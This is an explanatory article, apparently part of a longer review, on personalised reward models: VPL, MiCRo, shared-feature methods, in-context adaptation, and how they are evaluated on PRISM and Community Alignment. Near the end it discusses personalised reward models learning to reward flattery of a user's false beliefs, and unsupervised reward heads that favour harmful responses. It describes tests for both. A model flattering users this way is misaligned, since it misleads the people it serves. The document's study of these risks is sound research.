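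Kim and Kim suggest that the choices were noisy and hard to compress, and that the prompt and response already contained enough information to predict most labels. The penalty was too small to be the whole explanation. Collapse occurred with the penalty's weight, β, between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. At the middle value they tested, 0.000003, even a divergence of 100 would add only 0.0003 to the loss, while knowing the user's group lowers the loss by 0.355 per label in the 60/40 example. More likely, the reward model learns to ignore z early in training, before the encoder has found anything useful. Even a tiny penalty then pulls every user's z back to the standard normal distribution, because nothing opposes it. Kim and Kim's training curves fit this account, since the encoder's output varied at first and then drifted to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

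A z that varies between users doesn't prove that the method worked either. With two types of user and the middle β, about 90% of the entries in VPL's z varied, but VPL's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the pooled model's. The pooled model scored 62%, compared with 50% in the original experiments. This suggests that the two test sets had different shares of disputed pairs, so VPL's scores in the two papers aren't comparable.

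Kim and Kim propose checking for collapse by swapping the winner and loser in every pair a user has judged, then running the encoder again. The swapped choices describe someone with the opposite tastes, so z should change a lot. The mean of z reversed sign in a run that worked and stayed the same in a collapsed run.

Their version of VPL adds this reversal to the training loss, along with a more flexible distribution for z and a reward model that can adjust how strongly z affects the score. It took less than 2% more GPU time than VPL and avoided collapse in every run. But once the model is trained on the sign reversal, passing the swap check no longer shows that it uses z, so a builder should also give each user someone else's z and see whether accuracy falls. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses this kind of comparison to choose its training settings.

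The encoder can also fail without collapsing. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that in two simulated control tasks the encoder's output became undefined and training broke down. An encoder that works for annotators in the training data can also fail for new people. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested VPL on moderately diverse simulated users. It predicted 93.9% of choices for the users it was trained on but 84.1% for new ones, below the pooled model's 87.2%. Extra choices from a new user barely helped, because they hardly changed z. *VISTA* addresses this weakness by treating the encoder's output as a first guess and then adjusting it for 100 steps to fit the person's answers.

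### Several reward models and a router

Many preference datasets have no annotator IDs, so a builder can't train VPL on them. *MiCRo*, the method by Shen and colleagues, starts from anonymous comparisons and learns several reward models at once. Each is a "head", a small output layer on a shared network. A router, which is another small network, computes a weight for each head from the prompt. For one label, the loss is

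loss = −log [f₁(x) × p₁ + f₂(x) × p₂ + … + f_K(x) × p_K] + α × [f₁(x) log f₁(x) + … + f_K(x) log f_K(x)]

p_k is the probability that head k gives to the recorded choice under the Bradley-Terry formula, and f_k(x) is the router's weight for that head. The weights add to 1. The last part is smallest when all the weights are equal, which stops the router from putting nearly all the weight on one head. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.5 and choose the number of heads, K, in advance.

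Anonymous labels make it hard to know whether the heads represent real groups. In the 60/40 example, a router with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and heads that predict 90% and 10% gives the detailed answer a 58% chance. Heads that predict 70% and 40% give the same result, as do two identical heads that predict 58%. All three versions have a loss of 0.680, the same as a single reward model. Comparisons among several responses help only a little. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, the misfit caused by mixing two groups added only about 0.0035 per label to the loss.

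MiCRo can therefore learn groups that don't exist. It divides the labels among K heads whether the population has K groups, one group or a continuous range of tastes. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable as K increased, so high accuracy doesn't confirm that K matches the number of groups. The router's weights aren't reliable estimates of group size. The penalty term is 0.18 lower for two equal weights than for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so it pushes the router towards an even split even when one group is much larger.

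The heads still have to be matched to a user, and this step requires context. Shen and colleagues took about 50 comparisons for each attribute and added a description of the preference behind each choice to the prompt. They then updated the heads' weights with a rule called Hedge:

new weight of head k ∝ old weight of head k × e^(−loss of head k / τ)

Each head's loss is −log p_k, so when τ is 1 the rule multiplies the head's old weight by the probability that head gave to the user's choice, which is Bayes' rule. Starting from weights of 0.6 and 0.4, one short choice gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which rescale to 14% and 86%, as in the second row of the first table. A τ of 0.5 counts each choice twice, so one short choice moves the weights to 2% and 98%. That is too confident if people often contradict themselves.

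The router then learns to predict these updated weights from the prompt and the description, so a new user only has to say what they want and doesn't have to label anything.

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which each comparison has a written criterion such as clarity, humour or scientific rigour. The table shows average accuracy across the attributes:

| Reward model | HelpSteer2, 5 attributes | RPR, 9 attributes |
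|---|---|---|
| One head | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Several heads, same weights for every prompt | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Larger model trained on over 500,000 objective labels | 71.1% | 84.0% |

On RPR, MiCRo came within two points of a model that needed far more expensive data. On HelpSteer2, it scored two points higher on average than a single-head model. The gains were mostly on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and it scored about three points lower on both complexity and verbosity. Preferred verbosity is one of the clearest ways people's tastes differ, so the average gain makes the result look more encouraging for personalisation than it is.

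The 16-point gain on RPR also partly reflects a weak baseline. The single head in the table learned from about 5,800 labels chosen because the attributes conflicted. A single head trained on a general dataset of about 700,000 comparisons scored 80.0% on the same test, which closed most of the gap without any personalisation. MiCRo trained on those same comparisons scored 81.1%.

Finding the right head is a large part of the difficulty. When Shen and colleagues scored only the best head for each attribute, the averages were 81.1% on HelpSteer2 and 92.1% on RPR, well above the router's. The router also relies on users being able to describe their preferences. Someone who asks for a "better" answer gives it little information, even if their past choices show a clear pattern. And since nobody supervises what each head learns, one may learn to favour harmful responses. Shen and colleagues recommend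 testing every head on safety data and disabling any that scores harmful responses highly.

### Shared features with personal weights

A builder with annotator IDs can use a simpler model than VPL. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Bose and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same one:

r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y)

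Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that describe the response, called reward features, and w_u contains user u's weight on each feature. This is the weighted sum used to combine objectives, but nobody names the features or asks users for weights. Training learns both from the annotators' choices by minimising

loss = −log σ(w_u · (φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)))

where σ is the logistic function. The network that computes φ may have billions of parameters and serves everyone, while each user has only a few weights, such as 32. For a new user, the builder keeps φ fixed and fits the weights to their choices. This is logistic regression, a standard problem in which an optimiser can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

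Suppose the only feature is the amount of detail, which is 1 higher for the detailed answer. A weight of 2.2 then gives a 90% chance of choosing that answer, and a weight of −2.2 gives 10%. When a user has made very few choices, the builder has to limit the weights. If a new user has chosen the short answer twice, plain logistic regression keeps improving its fit as the weight falls towards minus infinity, so the predicted chance of choosing the short answer approaches 100% on the basis of two choices.

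Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1, which prevents this. But a user then can't put a negative weight on detail, so the model needs one feature that rises with detail and another that falls with it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, drops the restriction so that one person can dislike what another likes. To keep a system up to date as social values change, Freedman periodically fits weights for new annotators without changing the features. Citing earlier work, Freedman says that as few as ten comparisons per person can be enough.

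### Why more annotators can be worth more than more labels

A reward model that has to work for new people must learn from a wide enough range of people. Barreto and colleagues make this precise by asking how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss on the whole population. Take m annotators who each supply n labels. For a given model, the variance of the training loss is

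(V_within / n + V_between) / m

V_within is how much the loss varies between labels from the same annotator, and V_between is how much the average loss varies between annotators. More labels per annotator shrink only the first term. More annotators shrink both. If V_within is 0.04 and V_between is 0.01, the standard error of the average loss is:

| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Standard error |
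|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.004 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 20 people barely changes the error, because 20 people can't represent a large population however well the builder knows their preferences. Spreading the original 10,000 labels over 1,000 people cuts the error by a factor of six.

The formula favours one label from each of 10,000 annotators, and Barreto and colleagues note that their bound is smallest when every label comes from a different person. The bound measures how well the training loss represents the population, but it doesn't guarantee that the data can teach the model which tastes go together. If no two labels come from the same person, the data are no more informative about individual tastes than an anonymous pool, even with annotator IDs. A sensible compromise is to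 collect enough choices from each annotator to estimate their weights roughly, perhaps 10 to 50, and to spend the rest of the budget on more people.

In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new users rose with the number of training annotators, as the theory predicts. The researchers simulated annotators using 13 properties of a response that a program can calculate, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated annotator likes or dislikes each property, which gives 8,192 possible annotators. The reward model had to learn useful features on its own. After ten choices from a new user, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices, and most of the improvement came from the first 30 choices.

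For comparison, Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on pooled labels and then fitted its last layer to each new user. The fitted model did no better than the original, so features learned from an anonymous pool had apparently lost the information that distinguishes people. A builder therefore needs annotator IDs from the start of training. More complicated personal models also did badly, probably because ten choices are too few to fit them.

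Bose and colleagues simulated users from ten existing reward models and trained on 45 choices from each of 1,000 users. In the most diverse population, their method reached 93.3% accuracy with nine choices from each new user, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model and 86.5% for VPL. When the users had similar tastes, its lead over the pooled model fell to three percentage points.

The method fails when the features don't cover a person's tastes. If every training annotator was indifferent to analogies, the features may not capture them, in which case no weights can express a new user's preference for them. This could also limit Freedman's approach, since new values may concern differences that earlier annotators never cared about. When a user has given only ten answers, a few careless ones can also distort the weights.

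The features are also hard to interpret, although Barreto and colleagues expect a linear model to make each feature's contribution easier to understand. Without a restriction on the weights, a builder can mix the features together in many ways and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, without changing any rewards. Training therefore doesn't favor the version in which one feature means "brevity" and another "formality".

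Once the builder has a user's weights, they still have to use them to personalize the policy's responses. Barreto and colleagues generated up to 40 responses to a prompt and chose the one with the highest personal reward. The more responses they generated, the more often simulated users preferred the chosen one to the pooled model's pick. This needs no policy training, but generating 40 responses for every user request takes a lot of compute. Bose and colleagues suggest training one policy per feature and combining the policies, as Rewarded Soups does for named objectives. At the earlier estimate of $372 per small policy, training policies for 32 features would cost about $11,900.

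### Putting the choices in the prompt

A large model might not need separate parameters for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer on comparisons from many kinds of people, so that it learns to infer a person's preference from examples. The transformer receives a person's labelled comparisons together with a new pair and predicts their choice directly. As the person makes more choices, these are added to the input.

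Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention keeps making errors for some people, even with unlimited examples. The network averages a person's choices and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. But the average choice doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of the preference. If each choice counts as 1 or −1, the average is 0.46 for a reward gap of 1, 0.76 for a gap of 2 and 0.96 for a gap of 4. No fixed multiplier recovers all three gaps from these averages.

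They describe the problem as a basic limit of binary labels, even for expressive transformers, but they prove this only for the linear network. In their setting, where the features are known, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's weights from enough binary choices. The limit comes from the network's fixed linear step, and a more capable transformer could avoid it.

Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by twice the average time equals the difference in reward between the two options. In simulations with a small GPT-2 model, adding response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5%. On choices between foods by 42 real participants, it raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with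 16 examples. Timing is less likely to help with long AI responses, where it mostly reflects how much the annotator had to read. The theory also averages the times of several people who share the same preferences, which assumes that the builder already knows which people do.

Barreto and colleagues tried a simpler version, giving Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's choices and asking them to predict another. Neither did better than chance. Those models are now far out of date, and preferences about adverb counts are an odd thing to infer from examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model could predict choices based on ordinary tastes.

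### Test users made from objective labels

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from the expensive datasets they are meant to replace. Poddar and colleagues, Kim and Kim, and Shen and colleagues all turned labels for separate objectives into ordinary comparisons, hid the objective's name during training, and checked whether the method could recover the objective. MiCRo's second stage makes the objective available again, because the descriptions added to the HelpSteer2 prompts come from the dataset's own attributes.

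Hiding a known objective is a fair way to test an algorithm because researchers can check its answer, but the artificial users in these tests are a poor imitation of a real population. An artificial user who cares only about honesty applies the same standard to every prompt and never changes their mind. The users also come in only two or four types, and every "new" user belongs to a type the model has already seen. The types may not even represent distinct tastes. HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness ratings are almost the same, so a user who cares about one would nearly always agree with a user who cares about the other.

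The shared-feature studies depend less on objective labels but have a different bias, because their simulated users' preferences have exactly the form that the method assumes. Barreto and colleagues simulate people who add up their likes and dislikes, and Bose and colleagues define each simulated user's preferences as a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores. Bose and colleagues also compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, which makes a user's preference unusually clear. Their method also beat the pooled model on real annotators, though by as little as 2.4 points on new users in one test.

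## Checking whether a personalised reward model is worth having

Real annotators are harder to model than simulated users because their differences may be small and they don't always choose consistently. Most of the studies on real annotators found that personalisation adds about a percentage point or less to the accuracy of a good pooled model.

### How to run the test

The builder should hold out both people and prompts when testing the model. The reward model trains on choices from one group of annotators. It then adapts to some of the choices made by each person in a second group and predicts that person's other choices, which should involve prompts that were not in the training data. If annotators chose among four responses, all the pairs from that set should go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the model can memorise which response won. If the choices are dated, predicting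 each person's later choices from their earlier ones is an even stricter test.

A gain over an off-the-shelf reward model proves little, because training on any new labels may help. These comparisons are more informative:

| Compare the personalised model with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| A pooled model trained on the same labels | Whether the gain comes from personalisation or from extra data |
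| A pooled model with a correction for each person's use of the rating scale | Whether people want different things or just score differently |
| The same personalised model, given another person's choices | Whether it uses what it knows about the user |
| A language model with the user's earlier choices in its prompt | Whether personalisation needs a reward model at all |

The builder should repeat the test with different numbers of labels per new user, such as 0, 5, 10, 25 and 50, because every user starts with no labels and many will only ever provide a few.

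Detecting a small accuracy gain from personalisation takes a large test set. If the pooled and personalised models pick different winners on 10% of pairs, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 3,800 test pairs, and more if the pairs come from only a few people.

The model can work badly for some people even when its average accuracy is good, so the builder should also report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users. Using the same test pairs to find these users and to measure their accuracy makes that figure too low. If every user has a true accuracy of 64% and supplies 15 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth will average about 42% by chance alone. The builder can avoid this by using half of each person's test pairs to find the worst-served users and the other half to measure their accuracy.

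The results should also be compared with the highest accuracy any model could reach. People who contradict themselves on 32% of repeated questions pick their usual response 80% of the time, so no model can predict more than 80% of their choices. If the pooled model is right 64% of the time, a personalised model can gain at most 16 points, and part of that gap comes from the pooled model's mistakes about what nearly everyone wants.

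### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets record enough about real annotators to run most of this test. One is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots, two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Participants were paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £15,750 for the whole group. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

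In the representative US sample, even the most popular chatbot had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models on screen. The researchers also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everyone. Groups of 100 white participants chose models that did well on average across the US population but left non-white participants worse off than the models chosen by a representative group.

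Meta's Community Alignment dataset has more data per person. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India $28 to $90 an hour to choose the best of four responses.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
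| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The Community Alignment paper includes a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, and some descriptions mistakenly give that figure for Community Alignment itself. Survey participants chose among responses that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models tested on the same prompts varied much less. When a model wrote four responses independently, the set included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%, and Community Alignment uses that approach.

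The variety of responses matters for any test on PRISM, because annotators can't reveal a taste if all the responses are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM's original responses according to a single value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on the result. The models barely moved towards that value. When they repeated this with deliberately varied responses to the same prompts, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons. PRISM also limited responses to about 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. It therefore contains little evidence about verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

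### Gains on real annotators

*One Adapts to Any* compares several personalised methods on people who weren't in the training data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses PRISM and TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, and repeats each test over 20 random splits of the annotators:

| Reward model | PRISM, new people | TL;DR, new people |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 60.1% | 64.5% |
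| Bradley-Terry, pooled | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO, which reads the person's earlier choices | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL, which mixes a few typical sets of preferences | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe, the shared-feature method of Bose and colleagues | 63.1% | 68.6% |

Training on pooled labels added three to four points to the off-the-shelf model. The best personalised method then added nothing on PRISM and 0.8 points on TL;DR, which is less than the variation between splits. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026), a smaller study, divided 21 TL;DR annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models had accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for one pooled model, so all three were barely better than guessing.

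Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested directly how much the personal part of a reward model contributes. They split each person's feature weights in two:

weights for user u = shared weights + user u's own deviation

Setting every deviation to zero turns the fitted model into a pooled one. On 200 English-speaking annotators from Community Alignment, the full model was about 67% accurate, three percentage points better than the off-the-shelf model it started from. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for annotators with at least 250 comparisons, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On PRISM, a person's own weights also predicted their choices no better than another person's weights.

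Personalisation didn't help new users either. The researchers kept the shared weights fixed and fitted individual deviations from them for 60 people from Community Alignment who weren't in the training data. With five comparisons per person, predictions were 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights for everyone. With more comparisons, they were about as accurate as the shared weights.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the released code for LoRe. The code formatted winning responses as plain text and losing ones as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the winner by its punctuation. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%. The advantage that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on real annotators therefore isn't reliable evidence for personalisation.

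A negative result could also mean that the method can't find personal preferences. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method can find a strong difference even with PRISM's few labels per person. But they added the preference to the numbers that the off-the-shelf model had already computed for each response. The test therefore wouldn't show whether that model discards the details that distinguish people's tastes, as Barreto and colleagues found for features learned from an anonymous pool. *One Adapts to Any* uses similar features for most of its methods. The negative results are strong evidence against adding personal weights to an existing reward model, but weaker evidence that people's tastes are alike.

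The one large positive result comes from *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), where PAL reached 87.0% accuracy and LoRe 82.6% on new TL;DR annotators, against 73.7% for a pooled model. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where PAL did worse than pooling on data from the same source. Rezk, Pan and colleagues describe their version of the data as "binary stylistic preferences", so it may contain a sharper split than the annotators' ordinary choices. On PRISM, every personalised method they tried scored 3.6 to 25 points below the pooled model.

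### Correcting for how people use the scale

Some apparent differences in taste are only differences in scoring. Two people can rank four responses identically even though one gives scores from 60 to 90 and the other from 10 to 40. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this without retraining the reward model:

predicted score = α × reward + β

Each annotator has their own α, which stretches or compresses the scale, and their own β, which moves it up or down. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the population average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

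weight = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of this person's estimate)

Suppose people's offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and individual ratings vary by 23 points around the prediction. With five ratings, the weight is 0.49, so someone whose ratings average 20 points above the prediction gets a correction of about 10 points. With 20 ratings, the weight is 0.79.

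For 1,394 PRISM participants, the correction reduced the typical error in predicted scores by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. When Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, the reduction was 7.6%. The offset alone accounted for 7.5 of the 8.6 percentage points.

Giving each person an offset and a positive scale α does almost nothing to help the model choose between two responses. The offset cancels when the same person scores both, and α can't change which one ranks higher, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. But α can change how confident the model is. The average Bradley-Terry loss fell by 5.7%, though the loss on the median pair hardly changed. Raj links the improvement to people with unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets should cancel.

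The correction takes little effort and is worth making if the builder needs to predict ratings or combine scores from different people. It is also a good baseline, since a personalised model that only improves predicted ratings may have learned no more than the correction does. The correction needs about five ratings per person, and with three it did worse than no correction. Even with all the available ratings, it made predictions worse for 28% of participants.

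### More disagreement, larger gains, and a cost in safety

Personalisation can help only where people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* tests eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much their users disagree:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with opposite tastes | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
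| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five real annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The methods differed by up to 36% in accuracy where users strongly disagreed. On TL;DR, all but one performed about the same as the pooled model. The exception, which retrieved a user's past choices and put them in a language model's prompt, had accuracy close to chance, though the 7-billion-parameter model it used is weak by current standards.

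In Personal-LLM, one simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, the method with the best average accuracy captured them partly, and a separate reward model for each user succeeded. *One Adapts to Any* addresses such cases by giving more weight in training to users with a high loss. With its settings, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a weight of 0.73, and a user 0.5 below it gets 0.27. But users can have a high loss because they choose inconsistently, and giving them extra weight fits the model to noise.

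Personalising on the two simulated datasets also made reward models worse at safety and reasoning. A model that had been good at both lost up to 20% on those parts of RewardBench after fine-tuning on individual users' choices, but almost nothing after fine-tuning on TL;DR. These losses are measured against the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on pooled labels might have caused some of them too. A builder should therefore run the same safety tests on a pooled model fine-tuned on the same data, and check the results for individual users as well as the average.

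### Better scores don't guarantee better answers

People see the policy's answers, not the reward model's scores. Rezk and colleagues argue that training a separate policy for each user is impractical, so they tested a way to use a personalised reward model without doing so. At each step, the policy proposes likely next words, and the system picks the one with the best combination of likelihood and reward. This means the reward model has to score unfinished text, although it learned from complete responses.

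The test used papers by researchers who had written both the abstract and the title. The policy wrote a title from each abstract, and the score reflected how many words it shared with the researcher's own title. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points all led to scores of 45.9 or 46.0. Putting examples of the researcher's own titles in the prompt, with no reward model, gave 48.9. Across all the methods, accuracy on pairs had a slightly negative correlation with the quality of the titles.

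Evaluating the reward model by its own scores hid the problem. The pooled reward model's guidance raised those scores for 99.9% of titles, but the titles were no closer to the real ones than those from much less accurate models.

The experiment was limited. A good title can share few words with the author's, and the reward models had only half a billion parameters. The researchers also didn't train policies by reinforcement learning or choose among complete responses, either of which might make better use of an accurate reward model. Still, the result is a good reason to have people judge the final answers before paying to improve accuracy on preference pairs.

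Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested final answers with people. They used language models to infer facts and preferences about 50 users from 550 real conversations, then generated responses that took these into account. Human judges found the personalised response no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language model judges widely rated the personalised responses as better. Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated only modestly with them. The human judges were recruited annotators, who may have missed details that the original users would have liked. Still, a builder who relies on an AI judge to measure the benefit of personalisation will probably overestimate it.

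### Arguments for personalising anyway

In studies of real annotators, personalisation has sometimes made predictions worse. Raj's correction did so for more than a quarter of people, and in tests by Eldagla and colleagues, using five choices per person gave worse results than using none. Gârbacea argues in a June 2026 position paper that personalisation gives people with minority preferences much better service without making it worse for anyone else, but these results don't support the second half of that claim. A cautious system could avoid most of this harm by keeping the pooled model until a user has supplied enough choices, though that delays any benefit.

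Critics say that pooled models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that users can't know what they are missing because they have never tried a personalised model, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are fair, and a blind comparison of personalised and generic answers would settle them for a given product. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and prediction tasks. Rezk and colleagues built their title test from part of LaMP, and the gains in that test came from examples in the prompt, so LaMP results are better evidence for personalisation in general than for personalised reward models.

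Privacy is a more serious objection. A personalised model needs a record of each user's choices, and Gârbacea acknowledges that seemingly harmless preferences can reveal someone's politics, health or finances. Collecting less data and letting users inspect and delete their profiles would reduce the risk. But if testing shows that the personal part of the model doesn't make it more accurate, the builder has no reason to keep the profiles.

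A reward model trained on one person's preferences may also learn to reward telling them what they want to hear. A preference label doesn't show whether someone chose a response because it was right or because it agreed with them. Gârbacea answers that pooled models also influence people, by making their writing and opinions more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. That is a real drawback of pooling, but a pooled model can't tailor flattery to one person's beliefs. A builder can test for this with pairs in which one response is accurate and the other repeats a false belief the user holds. If the personalised model ranks the false response first more often than the pooled model does, it is unsafe to use for factual questions.

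Gârbacea would limit personalisation based on who bears the consequences. Tone, length, format and technical level mostly affect the user, so they can vary freely. Value-laden and sensitive topics need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety information and harm to other people should follow the same standard for everyone. These categories overlap. For example, a user who likes short answers may get one about fasting that leaves out the warning to see a doctor. A builder could apply the personal score only to responses that pass a common safety check.

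PRISM and Community Alignment mostly contain the kind of disagreement that calls for caution under this framework. Their designers deliberately sought out differences in values, and PRISM's design suppressed differences in length. The disappointing results on these datasets therefore do not show whether personalising style, the least controversial use, would work better.

### Who makes a million judgements

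Personalised reward models look cheap because users supply the labels. But ten comparisons from each of 100,000 users are a million judgements, which would cost $1 million at the $1 price used earlier. The builder may not pay for them, but someone still has to read the responses and choose. The table assumes that one comparison takes 30 seconds and that answering five questions about the same pair takes 1.8 times as long:

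| Work | People's time |
|---|---|
| Five objectives on 10,000 pairs, with three annotators each | 450 hours |
| 50 comparisons from each of 1,000 annotators, to train a personalised model | 417 hours |
| Ten comparisons from each of 100,000 users, to adapt it | 8,333 hours |

Training a personalised reward model takes about as much labelling as the objective-labelled dataset. Adapting the model to its users takes additional time, and with more than about 5,400 users, this takes longer than labelling that whole dataset. Separate objectives also need some input from users if each person is to have their own weights. If 100,000 users each spent a minute adjusting sliders, that would add 1,667 hours.

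Asking one person for five minutes is reasonable if the system's responses get noticeably better. With a gain of one percentage point, though, the system would make a better choice in only about one of every hundred pairs of responses. In the 60/40 example, where the groups want opposite things, ten answers from a user would raise accuracy from 58% to nearly 90%, and most users would notice the difference within a few requests. The pooled model could also learn from the same million comparisons, so the builder should count only the improvement beyond what that model would gain from them.

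Collecting signals from ordinary use, such as how users edit a response or how long they keep talking, saves users the effort of labelling responses. These signals are harder to interpret than labels, and rewarding longer conversations would encourage the flattery that critics worry about.

Giving each user a separate policy also adds computing costs. At the earlier estimate of $372 for a small policy, 100,000 of them would cost about $37 million. Gârbacea points to systems that serve thousands of small personal add-ons to one model from a single GPU, which makes them affordable to run, but someone still has to train each add-on.

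Asking users to describe what they want may be a better use of their time than asking them to compare responses. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every domain, but accuracy was nearly perfect when the model received the user's criteria. Real users may struggle to write such criteria, but writing a sentence takes less time than making ten comparisons, and users can read, correct or delete what they wrote.
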